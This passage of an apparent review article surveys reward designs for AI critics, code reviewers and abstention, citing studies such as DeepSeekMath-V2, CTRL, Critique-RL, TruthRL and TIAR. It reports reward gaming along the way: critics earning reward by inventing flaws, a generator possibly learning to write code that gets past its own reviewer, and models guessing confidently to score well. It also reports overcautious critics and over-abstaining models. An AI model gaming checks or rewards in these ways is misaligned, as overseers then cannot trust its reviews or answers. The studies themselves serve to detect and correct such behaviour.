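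However, F is small only if the false alarms are unsystematic. For example, a critic that always demanded more error handling would teach the generator to add it everywhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard to please its critic may become overly cautious or write in a stylised way that frustrates users. They argue that a single critic used both to train the generator and to review work in deployment could fail at both, so they train the deployed reviewer as a separate task, designed around how people work.

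The training tasks and designs are separate, but the Codex generator and the deployed reviewer are still the same underlying model. OpenAI recognises that such a model might learn to write code that gets past its own checks, and compares the reviewer's results on Codex-generated and human-written changes partly to watch for this. The comparison is only a proxy, because the two kinds of change may differ in difficulty and in how many bugs they contain.

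### Anthropic's reviewer and independent measurements

In March 2026, Anthropic released a reviewer for Claude Code that puts thoroughness ahead of speed. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, then the system verifies suspected bugs and ranks them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. An Anthropic spokesperson justified the price by saying that a shipped bug costs far more. The same reasoning would support a lower reporting threshold, since a larger S lowers the break-even probability.

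After Anthropic adopted the system internally, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Changes of more than 1,000 lines received findings 84% of the time, with an average of 7.5 issues, while changes under 50 lines received them 31% of the time, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code* reports that, according to the company, "marked incorrect" in that last figure means an engineer actively resolved the comment without fixing the issue. The figure leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignore, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms. At the time, Anthropic had not published a controlled comparison with flaws that expert reviewers had identified.

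Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes another source of feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every comment. Anthropic uses the totals to tune the reviewer, but the documentation does not explain whether this means training the model or adjusting its instructions. Because the buttons are attached to comments, developers can't use them to flag a bug that the reviewer missed. When the reviewer finds nothing, the developer sees a notice that it detected no issues, which doesn't list any suspicions that failed the verification step.

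The documentation also shows how customers can change the threshold. By default, the reviewer looks for bugs that would break a program in use and ignores missing tests, which were the subject of most of Vet's findings on Imbue's correct solutions. A customer can tell it to report only severe and almost certain problems in minor scripts, or to cite the relevant line for any claim about how the code behaves.

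Independent studies of other reviewers have found much lower acceptance. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, and found that developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. The study covered 239 GitHub projects and classified responses differently, so it does not prove that CodeRabbit is worse than Codex. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) also examined how often developers act on review comments, using 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. Such studies avoid a vendor's interest in the result, but they too do not measure the flaws that reviewers miss.

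In the CodeRabbit study, simple machine-learning models predicted which comments developers would reject, with an F1 score of up to 76% (F1 combines precision and recall). Such a predictor could filter comments or supply part of a critic's reward. But it would also learn from developers' mistaken rejections, so a critic trained on it might stop reporting a kind of real bug that developers tend to dismiss.

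Many tools improve precision by checking the critic's findings after it has written them. Cloudflare replaced its first attempt with up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinator that removes duplicates, judges severity and posts a single comment. OpenCodeReview discards comments that the changed code directly contradicts, and its precision ranged from 25.2% to 37.8%. Pereira and colleagues found that, for every model they tried, having a critic reflect on its own review raised both the share of known defects it caught and the share of its comments that were useful. Such checks add to the cost of each review, but training can instead discourage the critic from inventing flaws.

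### Penalising invented flaws with meta-verification

DeepSeekMath-V2's proof critic is the clearest example. Shao and colleagues had the critic describe any issues in a proof and then give it a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored the same proofs. The first version of the reward multiplied two numbers. The format reward was 1 if the critic's output had the required form and 0 otherwise. The score reward was

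R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the critic's score and s is the expert's. A critic that gave 0.5 to a proof the expert had scored 0 therefore earned 0.5, even if it had invented the flaws it listed.

To close the loophole, mathematicians rated a sample of the critic's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to give similar ratings. An analysis gets 0 if every flaw it reports is invented and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the reported flaws are real and the rest of the analysis is accurate, including the match between the flaws and the score. The critic's reward became

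R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Take a proof that an expert scored 0, and suppose the critic uses the right format and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes:

| Critic's analysis | Critic's score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the fatal flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the fatal flaw and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only invented flaws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
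| Reports the fatal flaw but treats it as minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reports nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the reward were the average of R_score and R_meta instead of their product, the critic in the third row would still earn 0.5 for a correct score with invented reasons, and so would the silent critic in the last row.

This reward also has a break-even point, which depends on how serious the suspected flaw is. Suppose the critic suspects one flaw in a proof that is otherwise sound. If the flaw would be fatal, reporting it earns 1 when it is real and 0 when it is not, while calling the proof sound earns 0 when the flaw is real and 1 when it is not. The critic should therefore report the flaw if it is more than 50% confident. If the flaw would be minor, calling the proof sound still earns 0.5 when the flaw is real, so the break-even point rises to 67%. With the score reward alone,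 it would be 50% in both cases. Meta-verification therefore makes the critic more cautious about small flaws, as OpenAI's formula does, although Shao and colleagues did not design it to save readers' time.

The meta-verifier penalises invented flaws but not missed ones. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no defects even if the proof contains obvious errors. R_meta is therefore closer to a measure of precision than of overall quality. Only the score reward discourages the critic from leaving out flaws, and if a proof has two fatal flaws, a critic that finds one of them and gives the proof 0 still earns the full reward.

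That affects how to read the rise in the meta-verifier's average rating from 0.85 to 0.96. Since each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, the meta-verifier must have marked down between 15% and 30% of the analyses at first and between 4% and 8% later. The critic could have achieved this by reporting fewer flaws in each bad proof, which would not show up in the figures. It probably did not do it by calling more proofs sound, because that would have made its scores less accurate, and they were not.

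Some outside evidence suggests that the critic was useful. Experts judged that the final proof-writing model, trained on the critic's scores, had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the generator's training and a very large search also contributed to that result, so it cannot show how much meta-verification helped.

### Comparing the critic's findings with an expert's

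Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the meta-verifier's task easier in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* by giving it an expert's analysis of each proof, which marked the first fatal error and any minor errors before it. The meta-verifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared the critic's analysis with the expert's, so it did not have to judge the mathematics afresh. Its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

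For a proof with a fatal error, the critic's reward was

- 1 if it found that error and all the relevant minor ones, with no significant false alarms,
- 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed some minor ones or raised a few unimportant false alarms,
- 0.5 if it rejected the proof but missed the fatal error or raised serious false alarms, and
- 0 if it accepted the proof.

For a sound proof, accepting earned 1 and rejecting earned 0. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this one lowers the reward for missed flaws as well as invented ones. But a critic that rejects a flawed proof for entirely invented reasons earns 0.5 here and nothing under DeepSeek's rules. The critic must list an error to reject a proof. If it cannot find one but puts the probability that the proof is flawed above 67%, it therefore has a higher expected reward if it invents an error than if it accepts the proof.

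Kong and colleagues compared this reward with one that depended only on the verdict, then made further changes to the critic. They tested each version on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

| Version of the critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
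| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more annotated proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With extra sound proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight checks that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a critic cannot score well by accepting or rejecting everything. The results are based on experts' verdicts, so they are better evidence than a meta-verifier's ratings of a critic trained to earn high ratings from it. Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts helped the critic reject more flawed proofs without rejecting more sound ones. The gain was 4.8 percentage points, which would be fewer than five proofs even if all 94 had been flawed, so it could easily be partly due to chance. The comparison also covers only verdicts, so it does not show whether the critic invented fewer flaws.

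Both rewards made the critic reject more sound proofs than it had before training. A better mix of training examples solved this problem. Kong and colleagues had chosen difficult proofs for experts to annotate, and most of these contained errors, so training biased the critic toward finding errors. They then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data. The share of sound proofs that the critic accepted rose from 56.8% to 81.4%, a much larger change than either reward had produced. A developer who wants fewer false alarms may therefore do better to train the critic on more sound proofs than to refine its reward.

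Untrained critics also had trouble giving sound reasons on the study's larger benchmark of 888 proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score for rejecting them fell to 55.1% when the meta-verifier also took its reasons into account. It also wrongly rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict and treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Such a critic often describes something that really is in the proof but misjudges how much it matters, so a meta-verifier has to check a flaw's severity as well as its existence.

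## Rewarding the critic for what its feedback changes

Developers can also judge a critic's feedback by what happens when the generator acts on it. Suppose a critic reports that the discount codes expire by the server's clock, and the generator rewrites the check. If a test that used to fail with the server on Paris time now passes, the critic earns a reward. Nobody has to list the program's flaws beforehand, and no person or meta-verifier has to grade the comment. A vague comment tends to earn nothing because the generator can't do much with it.

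One reason for this approach is evidence that a critic's verdicts can improve a great deal without its feedback becoming much more useful. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang et al., 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter critic to imitate a larger model's critiques, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the critic's verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before training. But the generator solved only 15.0% of the problems after reading its feedback, compared with 14.5% after reading the untrained critic's feedback and 14.4% with none. The trained critic often pointed to an error without explaining how to fix it.

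### Training on whether the revision passes

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this reward CTRL. The generator is Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, and it stays fixed throughout. The critic starts as a copy of the generator. It reads a program and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the generator then revises the program. The critic earns 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.

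At first, few critiques lead to a successful revision, so the reward alone gives the critic little to learn from. The researchers therefore had the critic write critiques after seeing the results of running each program. They then trained it to write similar critiques without seeing those results, and applied GRPO only after this training.

On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, the generator alone solved 7.88%. One round of CTRL's feedback raised this to 11.76%, repairing programs for 4.73% of the problems and breaking correct ones for 0.85%. The critic from the imitation stage had repaired 3.52% and broken 3.03%, so reinforcement learning helped mostly by making the critic break fewer correct programs. Five rounds of feedback raised the pass rate to 16.24%. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it had trained with. One round raised GPT-4o's pass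 rate from 20.61% to 23.03%. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, GPT-4o did better with feedback from the untrained critic.

An untrained critic that could see the test results also reached 11.76% on CodeContests, and it broke no correct solutions. CTRL is therefore most useful where tests exist for the training problems but not for the work the critic will later check.

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the quality of CTRL's verdicts. The critic's average F1 score for recognising passing and failing programs rose from 68.6 to 69.1.

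### Conservative and aggressive critics

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that poor verdicts limit how much a critic can learn from revisions. They trained critics of mathematical answers with three different rewards:

- **Correctness after revision** is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, as in CTRL.
- **Change in correctness** is the revised answer's score minus the original answer's score.
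- **The repair bonus** is 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 whenever the revised answer is wrong.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) instead sets a separate reward for each of the four things that can happen to an answer. The table compares all four schemes.

| Outcome | Original answer | Revised answer | Correctness after revision | Change in correctness | Repair bonus | ReCrit |
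|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preserved | Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Damaged | Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Left wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The first two rewards have the same effect when training compares critiques of the same original answer, because subtracting that answer's score lowers every critique's reward by the same amount.

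Both made the critic too conservative. It encouraged the generator to leave its answers alone, so it learned to protect correct answers but became little better at getting wrong ones fixed. The repair bonus made the critic too aggressive. It got more wrong answers fixed but did not learn to stop the generator from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose that approval leaves an answer unchanged, that criticising a wrong answer leads to a repair 20% of the time, and that criticising a right answer spoils it 40% of the time. Let q be the critic's probability that the answer is wrong. Under either of the first two rewards, criticising instead of approving changes the expected reward by

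0.2q − 0.4(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 67%. Under the repair bonus, spoiling a right answer costs only 0.2 points, so the second term shrinks to 0.08(1 − q) and the threshold falls to 29%. A critic that is about 50% sure of most of its verdicts would therefore approve nearly everything under the first two rewards and criticise nearly everything under the third.

A critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would avoid this problem, because its q would usually be close to 0 or 1. But none of the three rewards produced such a critic. Xi and colleagues found that each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worsened them on the other.

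### Rewarding verdicts before revisions

Critique-RL deals with this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic's reward depends only on its verdicts. In the second, it earns the reward for correctness after revision plus a smaller reward for a right verdict. A KL anchor keeps it close to the first-stage version, so that it doesn't get worse at judging while it learns to give better feedback.

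The researchers tested each part of the method on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 3-billion-parameter model as both generator and critic:

| Critic's training | Generator's accuracy after revision | Critic's verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL's method | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
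| Both, with no verdict reward or anchor in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Imitation accounts for 7.3 of the 11.7 points gained. Rewarding only verdicts worked about as well as rewarding only revisions, and the combination beat both. Starting with a verdict stage added only one more point on MATH but 2.8 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since each stage lasted up to 500 steps and repeating both stages raised accuracy on MATH to 51.0%. The choice of revision reward mattered less once the critic had learned to judge answers. Using the change in correctness or the repair bonus in the second stage lowered accuracy on MATH by less than a point.

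With a 7-billion-parameter model, Critique-RL raised the generator's accuracy by an average of 9.0 points across three sets of problems. It beat CTRL's method by 4.5 points on MATH and 6.4 on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), but by only 0.8 on AQuA.

Tang and colleagues combine the two signals differently. Their critic earns a revision reward only if it correctly judges the original answer to be wrong. The reward is the share of several revisions that are correct. They too began reinforcement learning by rewarding verdicts alone. On AIME 2025, this raised the generator's accuracy after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%, and adding the revision reward raised it to 21.2%. So more than half of the improvement came from rewarding verdicts, even though training the critic to imitate critiques with correct verdicts had barely helped. With a stronger generator, adding the revision reward raised accuracy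 by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but lowered it by 0.7 points on AIME 2024.

### Separating repairs from damage

ReCrit trains the model that receives the criticism rather than the critic. The model answers a science question, receives a stock comment, and then answers again. The comment challenges the answer, asks for a check, or expresses approval, but it contains no information about the question, so the model has to decide from its own reasoning whether to change its answer.

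Xu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter model. On average across chemistry, biology and earth science questions, the untrained model changed 2.78% of its answers from wrong to right after a comment and 2.68% from right to wrong. Rewarding only the final answer raised these figures to 3.89% and 3.72%, so the extra corrections and errors almost cancelled out. Separate rewards for the four outcomes raised corrections to 7.54% and lowered new errors to 3.33%. Adjusting the sizes of those rewards then cut new errors to 2.17% with little loss of corrections.

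The full system raised accuracy after criticism from 45.4% to 55.6%, but only part of that gain came from the reward. The last 2.6 points came from a separate model that reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses one to submit. That model also raised the share of spoiled answers from 1.68% to 4.58%.

Raising the penalty for leaving an answer wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.48% to 5.09%, while raising it to 0.4 led to fewer repairs and more damage. A large penalty encourages the model to change answers it has no good reason to doubt.

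These weights would not necessarily make a conservative critic more willing to criticise. Under ReCrit's scheme, the critic scores 1.6 points less for spoiling a right answer than for preserving it, and 1.1 points more for repairing a wrong answer than for leaving it wrong. With these values in the earlier calculation, the critic would have to be 74% sure that an answer was wrong before criticising it, up from 67%.

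### Testing the combination on web pages

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the timing of the two signals matters. In its system, WebLoop, a single model writes a web page, criticises it and revises it. As critic, the model reads the code and a list of requirements and marks each requirement as met or unmet. It never sees the browser test results, which are used only to calculate its reward.

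The verdict reward is

D = share of unmet requirements marked unmet + share of met requirements marked met − 1.

A critic that marks every requirement as met scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, no matter how many really are. The revision reward, H, is the average test score of three revisions minus the original page's score. WebLoop uses D alone for the first 15 training updates and H + 0.2D after that.

The researchers compared this schedule with three simpler rewards on a 9-billion-parameter model. The figures are scores out of 100 for the revised pages on two benchmarks:

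| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Revisions only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Using both signals from the start was no better than rewarding verdicts alone. The order in which the signals were introduced made the difference, and it mattered more than in Critique-RL's test on MATH. On WebRise, however, a model trained to revise its pages without any critique scored 40.0, higher than two of the versions with a critic. It scored only 26.7 on WebGen-Bench, so the critiques were clearly useful there.

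One of the researchers' examples shows what a revision reward can add. A petition page counted visitors as having signed as soon as they opened the signing window, which disabled the button. Two critiques of this page gave the same verdicts on every requirement, so both earned a D of 0.75. Only one identified the error, while the other recommended changing how the window closed. The model carried out each critique's suggestion, but only the first made signing work.

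### Who deserves credit for a revision

Revision rewards can also credit or blame a critic for something the generator did. In another of WebLoop's examples, two critiques identified the same missing line of code and recommended adding it. One revision added the line and passed the test, while another left it out and failed. Averaging the reward over several revisions reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

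The opposite error is to overlook a false alarm. One WebLoop critique claimed that a page's message selection was broken when it worked. The revision changed a hidden checkbox, and the selection still worked. The false alarm did not lower H, and only the verdict reward penalizes it.

The value of feedback also depends on which generator receives it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) varied the critic and the generator separately on writing tasks. A judge model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the generator's revisions improved by about the same amount as with smaller critics. When larger generators received the same critiques, their revisions improved considerably more.

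Xie and colleagues saw something similar before training CTRL. When given test results, a 32-billion-parameter critic raised the pass rate of a generator its own size by half, but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter generator by 11%. The 11% drop could mean as little as one fewer problem solved out of nine.

A strong generator may not need the critic. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) deliberately introduced problems into answers and asked models to improve them. A large model fixed 86.3% of the problems without feedback and 95.6% with it, while a small model went from 42.7% to 77.9%. If the reward is correctness after revision, a critic paired with the large model would mostly be rewarded for repairs that would have happened anyway. Comparing critiques of the same answer corrects for this, but it leaves few differences in reward for the critic to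 learn from. Good feedback can also fail because the generator doesn't act on it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models resist outside feedback, and the remedies it tried helped only modestly.

Kim and colleagues address these problems with a judge model that reads the task, the original text, the critique and the revision together. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the text improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this score outperformed an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic, as well as critics rewarded only for the quality of the critique or only for the quality of the revision. But the judge's mistakes affect the reward, and on writing tasks no test can catch them.

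A critic can also earn revision rewards by just supplying the answer, the shortcut mentioned earlier. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked this from their imitation data, but their reinforcement learning reward has no such safeguard.

### The need for a reliable check

A revision reward increases only for improvements that the final check measures. If the online shop has no test for time zones, the program passes both before and after the generator fixes the expiry bug, so a critic that found the bug earns no more than one that approved the program. This gap is serious because a reviewer is most valuable for finding flaws that the tests miss. A check can also miss side effects. On LiveCodeBench, programs revised with CTRL's feedback passed more often than the originals, but they also timed out more often (16.6% compared with 10.5%).

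Where no test exists, a reward model can score the revision. Xi and colleagues tried this on summaries of news articles. The average score rose from 19.7 without a critic to 19.9 with an untrained one and 20.8 with a trained one. The same reward model also supplied the training reward, so the critic may partly have learned what that model scores highly.

### No separate credit for doubt

Critics also struggled to judge unfamiliar work in another of Xi and colleagues' tests. Critics with 7 billion parameters checked a 72-billion-parameter generator's answers to TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics problems unlike those in training. The generator was right 21.4% of the time. Critics trained by other methods judged 21% to 23% of the answers correctly, about what they would have scored by approving every answer. Critique-RL's critic judged 46.6% correctly, still below the 79% it would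 have scored by calling every answer wrong. Its feedback nevertheless raised the generator's accuracy to 23.5%.

On problems like these, a critic might often do best to admit that it cannot judge the answer, but the four outcomes don't include that response. If the critic says it cannot tell and the generator keeps its answer, the critic gets the same revision reward as if it had approved the answer. A reward for correct verdicts makes abstaining even less attractive. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to help a model detect sarcasm in posts with images, treats feedback that brings no observable improvement as neutral. This avoids punishing the critic for failed advice, but it gives an honest abstention no more credit than useless advice.

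WebLoop goes further in discouraging abstention. It instructs the critic to recheck a doubt at most once, then "commit to a verdict and move on". It gives the lowest possible reward to any critique that doesn't mark the requirements as met or unmet in the prescribed form, which presumably includes an answer of "cannot tell". This training gives the critic no incentive to abstain unless the designer rewards abstention separately.

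## Giving "I cannot tell" its own reward

If a critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for either a wrong verdict or an abstention, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Suppose it cannot confirm the time-zone bug in the discount-code change and estimates a 40% chance that the bug exists. Approving the change has an expected reward of 0.6, compared with 0 for abstaining. Training gradually replaces abstentions with guesses. The simplest remedy is to give wrong verdicts a lower reward than abstentions.

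### The abstention threshold

Let a right answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose λ points. A model whose probability of being right is p can expect

p − λ(1 − p)

from answering. This is positive only when p > λ / (1 + λ), a form of Chow's rule, a result from 1970 about when a classifier should decline to decide. The abstention threshold is 50% for a λ of 1, 75% for a λ of 3 and 90% for a λ of 9. The critic above, with a 60% chance of being right, should approve the change if λ is 1 and abstain if it is 3.

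A designer can also move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, the threshold becomes (λ + a) / (1 + λ). With a λ of 1, raising a from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect on the threshold as raising λ to 3. The rule describes a model that knows p and maximises its reward, but training may not teach the model to estimate p.

### Why models learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this incentive helps explain why models still confidently state falsehoods after training. They show that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false claims.

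OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, but any wrong-answer penalty λ above about 0.04 reverses the order. At λ = 1, both models score below zero, so a model that never answered would beat them both.

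Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and that a mistake costs t / (1 − t) points while "I don't know" earns 0. This is Chow's rule in reverse, since the tester picks the threshold and works out λ from it. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (The 2025 text lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

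Stating the penalty for errors lets a single model adapt and do well under any penalty, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may do best under one and a bold model under another. Kalai and colleagues want to state the penalty in the instructions of established benchmarks, because separate tests for false claims have little influence while the main scores reward guessing. They acknowledge that a single penalty treats all errors as equally bad. Their later version of the argument is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

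The argument shows what a reward encourages, but not how much it has affected real models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models abstained on 20 datasets that include questions with no definite answer. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on body weight and the dog's weight isn't given. Depending on the dataset, models abstained on almost all the questions with no definite answer or almost none. Larger models were hardly better. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without that training. They often invented the missing information, or gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

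Kirichenko and colleagues also followed the Tülu 3 models through successive stages of training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. This supports the argument more directly than the 24% drop does, because it isolates a stage that used this kind of reward.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on six of the datasets. When a mathematics problem lacked necessary information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each abstained 62.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 67.9%. On questions whose answers had changed since training, the rates were 73.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 35.7% for GPT-5.2 and 19.6% for Gemini 3. That second test may be unfair to newer models, which might have learned the changed answers. Some samples also seem small. Scores on one dataset move in steps of about 7 points, which suggests it has only 14 unanswerable questions.

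### Training with a three-way reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the penalty for wrong answers into training. Their ternary reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. They compared it with a binary reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

TruthRL uses GRPO, which credits each response with its reward minus the average for the group. Suppose a model samples eight responses to a question, and two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The average ternary reward is −0.25, so each abstention gets a credit of 0.25 and becomes more likely. If five are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average is 0.5 and each abstention gets −0.5. Abstaining therefore gains credit when wrong answers outnumber right ones and loses it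 in the reverse case. TruthRL also divides the credits by the spread of the rewards, which changes their size but not their sign. Under the binary reward, an abstention always gets the same credit as a wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, when it could read retrieved documents. In every training run, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so only the reward for abstaining varied. Under the binary reward, abstaining also earned −1.

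| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The binary reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 percentage points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of right ones. Raising it again to 0.5 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of right ones. Chow's rule roughly predicts this, because raising the threshold for answering from 50% to 75% removes answers that are more likely right than wrong.

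Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best. But they measure success as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with a reward of 0 would score 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how useful an abstention is to whoever receives it.

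The model trained with the ternary reward abstained more often on hard questions, rather than at random. It abstained on 84.5% of a set of questions that almost no method could answer, compared with 24.0% of the full test. Models trained only for accuracy gave wrong answers to nearly all of the hard questions.

The behaviour also carried over to school arithmetic, which was not in the training data. The model abstained on only 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. R-Tuning, a supervised method, relabels a training question with "I don't know" if the model fails it in all 256 attempts. A model trained this way abstained on 91.3% of the arithmetic problems, even though it could solve most of them before training.

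The results were less favourable when models had to answer from memory, without retrieved documents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% on average across four benchmarks, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, it abstained about 91% of the time, and its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. By Wei and colleagues' own measure, it scored −1.7 on MuSiQue, slightly worse than a model that never answered.

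Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for abstaining on any question the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered Llama's average score across the four benchmarks from 25.6 to 23.2. They suspect that the list of questions the model didn't know went out of date as it learned.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

TIAR avoids a fixed list by estimating a question's difficulty from the responses that GRPO samples during training. The estimate is

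p̂ = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers),

and the reward for abstaining becomes 1 − 2p̂. It is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. Pan and colleagues reason that abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂.

This reward strengthens the incentive without changing the abstention threshold. An attempt has an expected reward of 2p̂ − 1, which equals the abstention reward of 1 − 2p̂ only when p̂ is 50%, the same threshold as under the ternary reward. With the ternary reward, abstaining is already worth 1 − 2p̂ more than attempting, and the new reward doubles that difference.

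Putting the new reward straight into GRPO can also reduce the credit for right answers. In the example with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is one third, so each abstention earns 0.33 instead of 0. This raises the group's average from −0.25 to −0.17, which leaves the two right answers with less credit. On hard questions, right answers are rare and the model most needs to learn from them, but this change weakens their training signal. In a test of this version, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%, while the F1 score for abstaining on the right questions rose only from 72.45 to 72.60. TIAR therefore calculates the credits from the ordinary ternary rewards, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the credit for abstentions alone.

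Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, divided into 31 datasets. With Llama, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of the 31, and higher accuracy on 11 of the 24 where they compared it. On six representative datasets, the change in F1 ranged from −1.3 to 2.1 points for Llama and from −5.9 to 1.1 for Qwen.

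The researchers describe TIAR as the best method in five of six categories, but that count includes ties and categories where it won with only one of the two models. They also trained each version only once, so chance could explain differences this small. Accuracy on one dataset was 54% with no adjustment, 55% with the full adjustment, and 37% when they multiplied the adjustment by 0.3. They think a small adjustment destabilises training, but ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern. They report an average F1 of 71.9 for TIAR, which is lower than the 72.45 they give for the ternary reward in the earlier test. So far there is little evidence that the adjustment improves on a fixed reward.

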